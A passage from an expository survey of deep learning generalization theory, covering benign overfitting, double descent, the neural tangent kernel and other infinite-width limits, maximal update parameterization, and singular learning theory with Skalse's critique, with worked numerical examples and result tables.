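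The answer depends on how much the inputs vary in each direction. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances along the different directions, from largest to smallest. Two *effective ranks* measure how many directions remain, in effect, after the first k:

r_k = (sum of λᵢ for i > k) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (sum of λᵢ for i > k)² / (sum of λᵢ² for i > k)

If the remaining directions all have equal variance, both ranks are simply the number of them. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times n. Overfitting is benign when three ratios are close to zero:

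- r₀/n, which means that the total variance is small compared with n times the largest variance. Otherwise the solution loses the signal.
- k*/n, which means that there are few important directions.
- n/R_{k*}, which means that there are far more unimportant directions than examples.

Up to a constant factor, the error due to noise is the noise variance times (k*/n + n/R_{k*}).

With 1,000 examples, ten directions of variance 1 and a million directions of variance 0.0001, r₀ is 110, k* is 10 and R_{k*} is a million, so the three ratios are 0.11, 0.01 and 0.001. The noise adds only about 1 percent of its own variance to the error, although the model reproduces every noisy label. Together, the low-variance directions give each training example an almost unique fingerprint, which the model uses to fit that example's noise. New inputs have different fingerprints, so the fitted noise hardly affects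 their predictions, as in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier. The low-variance directions also act like a ridge penalty, shrinking the ten useful weights by about 9 percent.

If all million directions had the same variance, r₀/n would be 1,000 and the signal would vanish, as in the bottom row of the regression table. The conditions are also restrictive in infinitely many dimensions, where variances that fall as 1/(k^α ln^β(k + 1)) make overfitting benign only if α is exactly 1 and β is above 1. Many more patterns of variance allow benign overfitting when the number of dimensions is large but finite.

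Bartlett and colleagues say that their theorem does not apply directly to deep networks, even very wide ones that behave almost linearly, because it assumes inputs built from independent components. It also assumes that the outputs are a linear function of the inputs plus noise. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that when the relation is not linear, the smallest-weight solution generally does not approach the best linear prediction, so we should not generally expect benign overfitting even in linear regression.

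### Folding the curve back into a U

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argue in *A U-turn on Double Descent* that the number of parameters, the horizontal axis of a double descent plot, combines two different quantities. The clearest example is random forests, where Belkin and colleagues had also found double descent. A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which sorts inputs into groups called leaves. Belkin and colleagues added leaves to a single tree until it fitted the data and could grow no further, then added more trees. Error follows the usual U or simply declines as leaves are added, and only falls as trees are added. The second descent starts where the experimenters switch from adding leaves to adding trees, and Curth and colleagues could move the peak, or remove it, by switching earlier.

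The switch is easy to miss in the random-feature model. Curth and colleagues proved that, past the threshold, the smallest-weight solution is equivalent to a two-step procedure that first condenses all the features into n combinations without using the labels, then fits an ordinary regression with n weights. Adding features beyond n improves the combinations but fits no additional weights. By alternating between fitting more combinations and adding more raw features, they could produce any number of peaks in test error.

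They then replaced the raw count with an *effective number of parameters*. Each method they studied predicts by taking a weighted sum of the training labels. To get the effective number, they sum the squared weights for each new input, average over those inputs, and multiply by n, the number of training examples. If a method averages the labels of the k nearest examples, each weight is 1/k and the effective number is n/k, so averaging more labels means fewer effective parameters. The error curves of trees, boosting and random-feature regression become U-shaped again when plotted against this number.

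In the regression table, the number of effective parameters per training example equals the variance column, because the noise has variance 1. A model with ten raw parameters per example has 0.11 effective ones, and a model with 1.1 raw parameters has ten. Past the threshold, the total error is 3.71 at 0.11 effective parameters per example, 3 at one and 10.36 at ten, so the curve is U-shaped. This supports Curth and colleagues' claim that the classical trade-off still holds. But the new measure is proportional to the variance, which is only one part of the error, so it describes the second descent without explaining why bigger models average more. That explanation still comes from the smallest-weight rule. Curth and colleagues also left out deep networks, which they name as the obvious next case.

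Polson and Sokolov reach a similar view from Bayesian statistics, in which a model includes a *prior*, a statement of which weights are plausible before seeing the data. Bayesian comparison penalizes extra parameters. Under a common approximation, each one must improve the log-likelihood (a measure of fit) by ½ ln n for n examples to justify its inclusion, or about 5.4 with 50,000 examples. But a large model can still predict well if its prior favours suitable weights, so Polson and Sokolov suspect that double descent is "partly a mirage" produced by the choice of prior. The regression table is consistent with this. Ridge regression is the Bayesian answer when the prior scatters the weights around zero, and the peak disappears when that prior has the right strength. But nobody has written down the prior that SGD corresponds to in a trained network.

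The peak was not new either. The physicist Manfred Opper described similar behaviour in 1995, and Loog and colleagues collected early examples in *A brief prehistory of double descent* (2020). *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) also traces the effect back to Opper, as part of an argument, discussed later, that deep learning needs no new theory. Belkin and colleagues suggest that statisticians missed it because they worked with small fixed sets of features and almost always used regularization, which flattens the peak. Curth and colleagues add that classical statistics often measured error on the training inputs with fresh noise in the labels. An interpolating model predicts the original training labels at those inputs, so extra parameters can't reduce this error.

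### A fact in need of a theory

Double descent matters less in practice than its fame suggests. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, note that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size. They attribute this to the regularization that engineers routinely use, including early stopping. They still credit double descent with leading researchers to re-examine memorization and the bias-variance trade-off.

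Double descent shows that networks generalize past a certain size but doesn't explain why, though writers often cite it as the explanation. Nakkiran and colleagues wrote that any theory of machine learning must be consistent with double descent, and that it rules out some natural conjectures, such as the idea that a slightly wider network or one more training example never makes performance worse. *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"*, a 2019 post by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, went further and used the result in an argument about AI systems, which a later section examines.

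The claim that test error follows this curve as models grow applies only to models with little regularization and to plots against raw parameter counts. Theorists can prove the explanation based on small weights for linear models, and theories of very wide networks have incorporated it. The mechanism in deep networks is undecided, and new proposals were still appearing in 2026, including *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* in January and *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* in November.

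## The neural tangent kernel and other infinite-width limits

The proofs that small weights explain double descent cover only linear models, but *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) proved that a deep network with infinitely wide layers trains like a linear model.

### Predicting from similarity

A *kernel* is a function k(x, x′) that scores how similar two inputs are. Kernel regression predicts a new input's label as a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs, with weights that give the right answer on every training example. Suppose two training inputs have labels +1 and −1, a similarity of 0.5 to each other and a similarity of 1 to themselves. The weights are then 2 and −2, since 2 × 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1 for the first input. A new input with similarities 0.8 and 0.4 gets 2 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. For n examples the formula is

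prediction = (k(x, x₁), …, k(x, xₙ)) H⁻¹ y

where H is the n × n table of similarities among the training inputs and y is the list of labels. A kernel is always the inner product of two lists of features, and kernel regression gives the same answer as fitting a linear model to those features with the smallest possible weights. The list can be infinitely long, because the formula needs only the similarities.

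### From a network to a kernel

Let f(x; θ) be the output of a network with weights θ, and let θ₀ be the starting weights. If the weights move only slightly, calculus gives

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f lists how fast the output changes with each weight. The right-hand side can be a complicated function of the input, but it is linear in the weights, with the starting gradients as its features. The matching kernel is the *neural tangent kernel*:

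K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

The neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′), measures how much training on one input changes the network's output on another. A gradient step on example x′ with squared error moves the weights by −η(f(x′) − y′)∇f(x′), where η is the learning rate, so the output at x changes by approximately −η(f(x′) − y′)K(x, x′). If the two gradients are perpendicular, the kernel is zero and the step barely changes the output at x.

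This rule holds for any network trained in small steps, as long as K is computed from the current weights. Normally K changes as the weights change. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the layers become infinitely wide, K at the start of training approaches a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the size of the random starting weights. They also proved that in this limit K stays the same throughout training.

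A network with one hidden layer of N units shows why. Its output is

f(x) = (1/√N) × Σ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · x)

with random starting weights of ordinary size, around 1. The factor 1/√N keeps the output at an ordinary size too, because N random terms partly cancel and add up to only about √N. The kernel at the start is an average over the N units, so for large N it hardly depends on the random draw. Each weight's gradient contains the factor 1/√N, so with 10,000 units each weight moves by only about 0.01 during training. One unit then changes the output by about 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but gradient descent pushes all 10,000 units in a helpful direction, and together they change it by about 1. The kernel is an average of quantities that each change by about 1 percent, so it changes by at most about that much. As N grows, this change shrinks to zero while the change in output does not.

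If the kernel stays fixed and the network's output starts at zero, the trained network makes the same predictions as kernel regression. Jacot and colleagues proved their results for infinite width and a limited training time. In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) proved that a ReLU network of finite but large enough width, trained to the end, agrees with kernel regression on a new input to within any chosen margin.

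### What a fixed kernel makes provable

Training had been hard to analyze because a network's loss, as a function of its weights, is full of hills and valleys. The squared error is a simple bowl as a function of the network's outputs, and a fixed kernel lets theorists analyze training in terms of those outputs. The errors on the training examples split into independent patterns, one per eigenvector of the kernel matrix H, and each pattern shrinks as e^(−λt), where λ is its eigenvalue and t is the training time. If every eigenvalue is positive, the training error goes to zero. Jacot and colleagues proved that they are positive for networks with at least one hidden layer when the inputs all have the same length and the activation function is not a polynomial.

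The patterns shrink at very different speeds. At time 1, a pattern with eigenvalue 10 has fallen to about 0.005 percent of its original size, while one with eigenvalue 0.1 is still at 90 percent. If the fast patterns carry the signal and the slow ones carry mostly noise, stopping training early avoids fitting the noise, which gives a reason for this long-standing engineering practice.

The kernel also yields generalization bounds that one can compute from the training set. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) describes one by Cao and Gu for a network of depth L. Up to constants, it is

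L × √(yᵀH⁻¹y / n)

In the example with two training inputs, yᵀH⁻¹y is 4 when the labels are opposite and 1.33 when they are the same. It is small when similar inputs have similar labels, a pattern that random labels break. The bound can therefore differ between the true-label and random-label runs of Zhang and colleagues, whereas the VC dimension is the same for both. Simon and colleagues report that theorists can now also predict the typical test error of kernel regression accurately by taking the structure of the inputs into account. They also report that linearized networks reproduce double descent.

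### Kernels against real networks

Arora and colleagues found an efficient way to compute the exact kernel for convolutional networks and used it to test infinitely wide networks on CIFAR-10. For comparison, they trained ordinary networks with 1,024 channels per layer, without weight decay, data augmentation or batch normalization. Half the networks used *global average pooling*, which averages each filter's response over the whole image before the last layer.

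| Layers | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.97% | 64.47% | 63.81% | 70.47% |
| 6 | 64.11% | 66.03% | 83.75% | 76.73% |
| 11 | 69.48% | 65.90% | 82.92% | 77.43% |
| 21 | 75.57% | 64.09% | 83.30% | 77.08% |

The best kernel reached 77.43 percent accuracy, about ten points more than any earlier kernel that did not adapt to the training data. But the finite networks gained far more from depth. With 21 layers and no pooling, the finite network beat its kernel by more than 11 points. Arora and colleagues concluded that theories based on this limit probably cannot fully explain the success of neural networks.

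*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) made a broader comparison, starting with networks trained at a small learning rate without regularization, the conditions under which the theory should hold best.

| Architecture | Network | Tangent kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 47.82% | 58.05% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 56.68% | 66.64% |
| Convolutional, pooling | 80.26% | 76.97% |

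Infinite width helped the first two architectures, partly because a finite network's predictions depend on its random starting weights. Averaging the outputs of 64 fully connected networks removed most of that randomness and raised accuracy to about 58 percent, matching the kernel.

Lee and colleagues then added ordinary training practices one at a time. Weight decay and large learning rates each made even wide networks behave differently from the kernel. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, whereas the theory requires them to stay near their starting values. A learning rate above a critical value can push the network out of its initial region of high curvature. With weight decay and early stopping, the accuracy of one version of the convolutional network without pooling rose from 60.73 to 75.85 percent, compared with 66.78 percent for its kernel.

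A related kernel describes an infinitely wide network in which only the last layer learns. It usually did better than the tangent kernel, even though the tangent kernel accounts for training in every layer. In the best runs with pooling, the last-layer kernel reached 84.8 percent and the tangent kernel 83.7 percent. In this limit, training the lower layers apparently adds little.

### Lazy training

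Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argued that the linear behaviour depends less on the number of weights than on the scale of the output. They called it *lazy training* because the weights hardly move while the loss falls.

Even a model with one weight can be lazy, meaning that its weight moves so little in training that the model stays nearly linear in it. Let the output be α(w² − 1), starting at w = 1, where the output is zero, and let the target be 1. With α = 1, the weight has to reach 1.414, and the slope of w² changes by 41 percent. With α = 100, the weight only has to reach 1.005, and the slope changes by 0.5 percent, so a straight line approximates the model well throughout training. Chizat and colleagues proved that almost any smooth model behaves this way if its output starts at zero and α is large enough. The usual 1/√N scaling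 produces the same effect in wide networks without anyone choosing it.

To see whether lazy training could explain good performance, they took VGG-11, a standard image network, and raised α from 1 to 10 million. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped and then levelled off as the network became linear. They also tried wider networks to give the linear versions a better chance:

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
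|---|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11, ordinary | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, linearized | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide ResNet, ordinary | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| Wide ResNet, linearized | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Other linear methods, which use hand-designed or random features, reached 82 to 84 percent. The gap makes the theory look weaker than it is, though, because the linearized networks did not fit their training data. Some of the error patterns have tiny eigenvalues and shrink extremely slowly. Lee and colleagues found the same problem in a linearized pooling network, which was still below 90 percent training accuracy after more than 10 million steps. Solving the kernel formula exactly avoids this problem and leaves the gap of 5 or 6 points to finite networks that Arora and colleagues measured.

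In a smaller experiment, Chizat and colleagues generated labels with a "teacher" network of three hidden units and trained larger networks to imitate it. The trained units turned to line up with the teacher's three directions when the starting weights were small, but barely moved when the starting weights were large, which is the lazy case. Both networks fitted the training data, but with 100-dimensional inputs the test error rose as the starting weights grew.

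### Tasks that need far more data

Simon and colleagues list several proofs from 2022 that neural networks can learn certain functions from fewer examples than kernel methods need. These functions depend on only a few directions in a high-dimensional input, and a network can learn which ones.

The task that Wen and colleagues used to study sharpness, in which the label is the product of the first two of 30 numbers, also shows a limit of the tangent kernel. Because a fully connected network starts from random weights, its tangent kernel treats all 435 possible pairs alike. Kernel regression always predicts with a weighted sum of n functions, one per training example, and the labels affect only the weights. With 100 examples, these functions span at most 100 dimensions. The 435 possible products are uncorrelated with one another, so on average the functions can account for at most 100/435,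 or 23 percent, of the variance of any one product. The mean squared error is then at least 77 percent of the error from always predicting zero.

Wen and colleagues' network made no errors after the same number of examples. A kernel of this kind needs on the order of d²/2 examples for inputs with d numbers, because it has to cover every pair of those numbers.

### No features learned

*Feature learning* means that a network's internal representations change during training. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, calculated the size of this change in a network with one hidden layer of N units. Under the scaling that gives the tangent kernel, each unit's response to an input changes by about 1/√N, so an infinitely wide network keeps its random starting features.

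In the tangent-kernel limit, *pretraining*, in which engineers train a network on one large task and then adapt it to others, does not usefully change the features. Yang and Hu proved that replacing the last layer of a network pretrained in this limit and training it on a new task works no better than starting from random weights. They also computed the limit for Word2Vec, an early method for representing words as lists of numbers. The representations of American cities and states were essentially random, whereas a network that learned features separated the two groups. They called this a "fatal weakness" of the theory as a model of networks in practice.

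### Dividing by N instead of √N

Around 2018 several groups, including Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, and Chizat and Bach, studied another infinite-width limit. They divided the output of a network with one hidden layer by N instead of √N, and raised the learning rate to match. For 10,000 units, rough sizes are:

| | Divide by √N | Divide by N |
|---|---|---|
| Output before training | 1 | 0.01 |
| Movement of each weight that changes the output by 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
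| Change in each unit's response to an input | 0.01 | 1 |

When each unit contributes only 1/10,000 of its value to the output, all the units have to change a great deal to change the output by 1. The weights therefore move by the same amount however wide the network is, and the kernel changes with them. Theorists call this the *mean-field* limit, after a method in physics that replaces the interactions among many particles with their average effect. They track how the units are distributed over possible weight values. This distribution follows a deterministic equation, but the equation is nonlinear, so theorists lose the simple formula for the trained network. At first the theory also covered only networks with one hidden layer.

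### One family of limits

Yang and Hu put both limits into a single family that covers networks of any depth. Three kinds of exponent describe how a network changes with its width n:

- **a**: the network multiplies each layer's trainable weights by n^(−a).
- **b**: the starting weights have a typical size of n^(−b).
- **c**: the learning rate is proportional to n^(−c).

Each layer has its own a and b. Yang and Hu used these exponents to calculate a number r that sets how much training changes the last hidden layer's responses, which is about n^(−r). If r is negative, the responses grow without limit as the network widens. If r is zero, the network learns features. If r is positive, the changes vanish and the network follows a fixed kernel. The tangent-kernel scaling has r = 1/2 and the mean-field scaling has r = 0.

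They proved that every scaling in the family that neither blows up nor leaves the output unchanged gives either feature learning or a fixed kernel, never both. The proof assumes a smooth activation function and a number of training steps that does not grow with width. It also covers the default scaling in common software, where keeping the learning rate constant as the network widens makes the output blow up. Shrinking the rate in inverse proportion to the width prevents this but leaves a fixed kernel.

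These results rely on *Tensor Programs*, a method that expresses all of training as a sequence of matrix multiplications and operations on single units. When the width is large, the responses of the units in a layer behave like independent draws from one distribution, and a general theorem gives that distribution at every step. Yang and Hu used the method to compute feature-learning limits for Word2Vec and for recognizing handwritten characters from a few examples. On both tasks, the infinitely wide network did better than its tangent kernel and finite networks, and the finite networks approached it as they got wider. Arora and colleagues had suggested from their CIFAR-10 results that finite width has its own benefits, but Yang and Hu's results suggest that the kernel's worse performance comes at least partly from the choice of scaling.

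### Tuning a small network for a large one

Among the scalings that allow feature learning, Yang and Hu singled out one they called the *maximal update parameterization*, or μP, which lets every layer change as much as possible without anything diverging. For a network with one hidden layer, μP is equivalent to the mean-field scaling.

A small linear network shows the problem that μP corrects. Its output is (V · U)x, where x is a single number and U and V are lists of n weights, forming the first and second layers. By default, the weights in U start at size 1 and those in V at size 1/√n. One training step with learning rate 1 changes V by θU and U by θV, where θ depends on the error. The change in V alters the output by θ(U · U)x, which is about θnx, while the change in U alters it by θ(V · V)x, which is about θx. With 1,000 units, the update to the second layer therefore alters the output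 about 1,000 times as much as the update to the first. Cutting the learning rate to a thousandth keeps the output from blowing up, but the first layer then hardly learns. Under μP, V starts at size 1/n and has learning rate 1/n, while U has learning rate n. The update to each layer then alters the output by about θx at any width.

The general rules, compared with the default, are:

| | Input weights | Hidden weights | Output weights |
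|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of starting weights | unchanged | unchanged | 1/n² instead of 1/n |
| Learning rate with SGD | n times larger | unchanged | n times smaller |
| Learning rate with Adam | unchanged | n times smaller | n times smaller |

These rules can save engineers a great deal of computation. Training depends on *hyperparameters*, settings chosen in advance, such as the learning rate. Under the default scaling, the best settings change with width. Yang, Hu and their collaborators found in *Tensor Programs V* (2022) that the best learning rate for a network trained on CIFAR-10 shifted by about a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192. Under μP it did not shift, so they could tune a small network and copy its settings to a large one.

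They tried this on a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with 6.7 billion parameters. They searched for good settings on a model with 40 million parameters, which took 7 percent as much computation as training the large model once. The large model then beat the published GPT-3 of the same size on most of the reported tests and was comparable to one twice as large. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the settings, because the new model also used more precise arithmetic and a different form of attention (the operation by which a Transformer relates words to one another). The team retrained the original to check, but accidentally used the wrong form of attention.

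A translation experiment controlled better for computation. The team tuned a 40-million-parameter Transformer either directly or by tuning a 4-million-parameter version and copying its settings. Both methods had the same total computation budget, and the team repeated the search 25 times. The median score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, was 35.33 with the small version and 35.00 with direct tuning. When the team copied settings under the default scaling, training diverged.

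These successes concern optimization more than generalization. The team mainly studied training loss and found that regularization settings, such as dropout and weight decay, do not transfer in the same way, because the right amount depends on both model size and dataset size.

### Whether the theory earned the result

One objection is that the scaling rules can be derived without the theory. The linear network with U and V gives the right rules for its two layers using only the law of large numbers. In *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, Chan credits this line of work with a real practical success but acknowledges that one can rederive μP from a toy model. A reader replied that the method is "just solving for the values of the parameters that keep activation magnitudes stable".

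The toy calculation covers one step of a linear network. The theorems cover deep nonlinear networks over many steps and classify the alternatives, which let Yang and Hu show that the default scaling either blows up or stops learning features. *Tensor Programs V* also argues that μP should be the only scaling that lets settings transfer across width. But the objection does limit what the practical success can confirm. Since a toy model and the full theory give the same rules, good results with those rules are no evidence for the theory's more detailed account of which features a network learns.

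The theory also doesn't fully explain why tuning on a small model works. Such tuning is worthwhile only if the best settings stop changing with width long before the network's predictions do. If both stopped at the same width, the small model would perform as well as the large one. Experiments show that the settings do stop changing much earlier, and *Tensor Programs V* calls the reason a theoretical puzzle.

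### One regime among several

The tangent-kernel theorems still hold, but they apply only to networks whose weights stay near their starting values, so they don't explain why other networks trained from scratch generalize. Simon and colleagues say the theory often overestimates how much data a network needs. It may still matter in practice, since they cite recent evidence that language models come close to meeting its condition on the weights during fine-tuning, when engineers adapt a trained model to a new task with comparatively little further training.

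Theorists now widely accept that infinitely wide networks can learn features. But theorists have no equivalent of the kernel regression formula for that case, and each model they can solve describes only part of what happens when both the features and the output change.

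## Singular learning theory

The tangent kernel makes training tractable by letting a network's width go to infinity. Singular learning theory keeps the network at its actual size and lets the number of training examples grow. Its founder, the statistician Sumio Watanabe, started from the redundancy that Dinh and colleagues used against flat minima, in which many weight settings compute the same function. Watanabe proved that this redundancy reduces the penalty a model incurs for its parameters, at least for a Bayesian learner, which averages over all weight settings rather than following one path toward lower loss.

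### The price of a parameter

A Bayesian learner starts from its prior over the weights and shifts probability towards the settings that fit the data. The result is the *posterior*. How much of it a region of weight space receives depends on the region's *free energy*:

F = −log ∫ exp(−n L(w)) φ(w) dw

Here n is the number of training examples, φ is the prior, and L(w) is the average training loss at weights w, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the right answer. The integral runs over the region. A region can have low free energy because it contains weight settings with very low loss or a great many with fairly low loss. Lowering the free energy by 1 multiplies the region's probability by about 2.7.

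For classical models with d parameters and plenty of data, the formula simplifies to

F ≈ n × (lowest loss in the region) + (d/2) log n

The second term is the penalty of ½ log n per parameter that Polson and Sokolov used. For the small Inception network and its 50,000 pictures, it comes to about 8.9 million. A model that guesses among the ten classes has a total loss of 50,000 × log 10, or about 115,000, so by this formula a Bayesian should prefer guessing to the network, even if the network fits the data perfectly.

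The derivation assumes a *regular* model, in which different weights always give different functions and the loss rises like a bowl in every direction from the best setting. Neural networks meet neither condition. For example, the weights of ReLU layers can be rescaled without changing the function, and a hidden unit's incoming weights have no effect if its outgoing weight is zero. Statisticians call models that are not regular *singular*.

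### How fast the region of good weights shrinks

Two models, each with two weights, show how the set of perfect solutions can differ. The correct answer is always zero for both. The first model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with a separate input for each weight, and its loss exceeds the minimum by w₁² + w₂² (for standard inputs, and ignoring a constant factor). The second predicts w₁w₂x, and its excess loss is w₁²w₂². The first model is perfect only when both weights are zero, but the second is perfect when either weight is zero, so its solutions form a cross in the plane of the two weights.

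This is the area of low loss within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1:

| Allowed excess loss | Area for w₁² + w₂² | Area for w₁²w₂² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.031 | 1.32 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00031 | 0.22 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000031 | 0.032 |

The allowed loss in each row is a hundredth of that in the row above. The first area also shrinks by a factor of 100 from row to row, but the second shrinks only six- or sevenfold. In the last row, the second area is about 10,000 times the first.

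Watanabe found the general law. The volume of the region whose loss is within ε of the minimum is approximately

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

when ε is small. The exponent λ is the *learning coefficient*, which is 1 for the first model and ½ for the second. The whole number m, called the multiplicity, is 1 for the first and 2 for the second. Halving the allowed loss shrinks the region by a factor of about 2^λ, so λ is the number of extra bits it takes to specify the weights each time the tolerance halves.

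When the loss is a product of even powers of the weights, λ is 1 divided by the largest exponent, and m is the number of weights with that exponent. For w₁²w₂², λ is ½ and m is 2. For w₁²w₂⁴, λ is ¼ and m is 1. When the loss is a sum of parts that share no weights, the λ values of the parts add up, which is why a regular model with d weights has λ = d/2. A theorem that Heisuke Hironaka published in 1964 lets mathematicians convert more complicated losses into products by changing coordinates, with a correction for the stretching this causes. The theorem requires the loss to be *analytic*, a strong form of smoothness.

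The free energy of a region around a minimum w* then becomes

F ≈ n L(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + terms that stay bounded as n grows

With a million examples, log n is 13.8, so the penalty is 13.8 for the first model and 6.9 for the second. The multiplicity lowers the second penalty by 2.6, to 4.3.

Watanabe's other main result is that a Bayesian learner that predicts by averaging over its posterior has an expected log loss on new examples about λ/n above the best possible. With the regular value of λ, d/2, the Inception network would have an excess loss of 16.5, though random guessing has a loss of only 2.3. With a λ of 5,000, the excess would be 0.1. Nobody knows the true coefficient of such a network, but it could be far below d/2 because the network is singular.

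The learning coefficient avoids two earlier objections. It depends on the source of the data as well as on the network, so unlike the VC dimension, it can differ between true and random labels. It also stays the same when the weights are rescaled. In the one-unit network from the discussion of flat minima, the minimum at w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1 and the one at w₁ = 10, w₂ = 0.1 differ about fiftyfold in sharpness, but both have a learning coefficient of ½. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Local Learning Coefficient* that no smooth, reversible change of coordinates alters the coefficient. Such a change does alter the volume at any one value of ε, but not the rate at which the volume shrinks.

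The formula also predicts that the posterior can shift suddenly from one solution to another as data accumulate. Suppose one solution has an average loss of 0.501 and a coefficient of 10, and another has a loss of 0.500 and a coefficient of 50. Over n examples, the second solution's total loss is 0.001n lower, but its complexity term is 40 log n higher. Below about 530,000 examples, the posterior concentrates on the simpler, slightly worse solution, and above that, on the second. Watanabe calls a sequence of such jumps the *singular learning process*.

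### Estimating the coefficient of a real network

Mathematicians can calculate λ exactly for only a few kinds of model. Lau and colleagues therefore defined a *local learning coefficient* for the neighbourhood of one set of trained weights w* and found a way to estimate it:

1. Start at w* and let the weights wander. Each step moves them slightly downhill on a random batch, adds random noise and pulls them back a little towards w*.
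2. Average the training loss over the places they visit.
3. Compute λ̂ = nβ × (average loss while wandering − loss at w*).

The number β sets how strongly the loss restrains the weights as they wander, and its recommended value is 1/log n. The method can be checked on a model with one weight. If the loss is w², the average excess loss is 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives an estimate of ½. If the loss is w⁴, the average is 1/(4nβ) and the estimate is ¼. Both agree with the volume rule. The estimate is lower for a more degenerate minimum, where the weights can move more freely without raising the loss much.

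Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks, which have no ReLU or similar operation between layers. A theorem by Miki Aoyagi gives the exact coefficients of these networks, and the estimates matched them for models with up to 100 million weights. Lau and colleagues also trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next) all produced lower estimates and higher test accuracy, even where the training loss had reached zero. Since the true coefficients of ResNet18 are unknown, these results support only comparisons between similar networks.

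The estimates are less reliable for large language models. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) describe several problems in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. The theorems behind the wandering procedure assume conditions that neural networks do not always meet. Changing β changes the estimate, although in principle it should not, and the recommended value of β gave unstable estimates in their networks. The estimates may also be systematically biased. One estimate for a model with 6.9 billion weights took about three and a half hours on a powerful graphics processor.

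### Stages of training and limits of compression

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues trained a two-layer Transformer with about 3 million weights to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and used the estimator to estimate the coefficient throughout training. They divided training into five stages based on plateaus in the estimates, then searched for changes in the network that coincided with each stage.

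| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The network learned which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common phrases of three or four tokens and began to use word position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Components formed that attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | "Induction heads" formed, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it |
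| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

A second Transformer, which learned to solve small regression problems from examples in its input, also went through five stages. In that network, Hessian-based measures did not show the clear boundaries between stages that the coefficient did. Training runs from other random starting points divided into similar stages.

The match between plateaus and changes is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because the researchers drew the stage boundaries first and then looked for changes within each stage. They present the two networks as case studies and describe the link between Bayesian theory and ordinary training as an analogy. The estimated coefficient also fell in the third stage, which fits the standard picture badly, since the textbook jumps of the singular learning process go to solutions with lower loss and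 a higher coefficient. A fall is consistent with the formula, because a lower λ at equal loss also reduces free energy, but these stages still lack a full explanation.

Urdshals and colleagues compared the estimated coefficients with how far a model can be compressed, which engineers can measure directly. They used Pythia, a family of public language models, in sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, and compressed the models by quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a limited number of values. For many checkpoints saved during training, they found the smallest number of values that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. Models with higher estimated coefficients needed more values. Over a large part of training the relation was close to linear, with an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit.

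The theory gives a reason to expect this, since a lower coefficient means a larger low-loss region, which leaves more room for rounding errors. But the estimated coefficient and the number of values needed both rose during training, so they could correlate across the checkpoints of one run for that reason alone. The linear fits also leave out some checkpoints. When the models were compressed by replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones, the relation was looser and flattened out late in the training of the largest model. The experiment is good evidence that the estimator measures some form of complexity at this scale, but it did not test whether models with lower coefficients do better on new data.

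### Skalse's objection and Murfet's reply

Some accounts of the theory claim more than its theorems prove. A summary of *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, states that the theory "explains why neural networks generalize". The theory also underlies a research programme in alignment, discussed in a later section.

*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023) argues that the theory does not explain why deep networks generalize. A Bayesian learner's inductive bias has two sources: the prior over its weights, and the map from weights to functions, which the architecture fixes. Watanabe's theorems hold for almost any prior and a vast range of maps, so they apply equally to a network that favours functions suited to photographs and to a model that favours absurd ones. Skalse calls the result on generalization a "Bayesian sleight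 of hand", since it guarantees good predictions only on the kinds of problem that are already likely under the model's built-in prior. The result also concerns learning with unlimited data, which classical theory had already explained, whereas the puzzle is why networks do well with little.

Skalse's example is a model with 15 weights that fits polynomials up to degree 4. The constant term is a single weight, the coefficient of x is a product of two, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. Given one data point, x = 1 and y = 1, the model can fit it with f(x) = 1 or f(x) = x⁴, among other functions. The constant function is the sensible guess, but Skalse argued that x⁴ has the lower learning coefficient, because more directions in weight space leave it unchanged.

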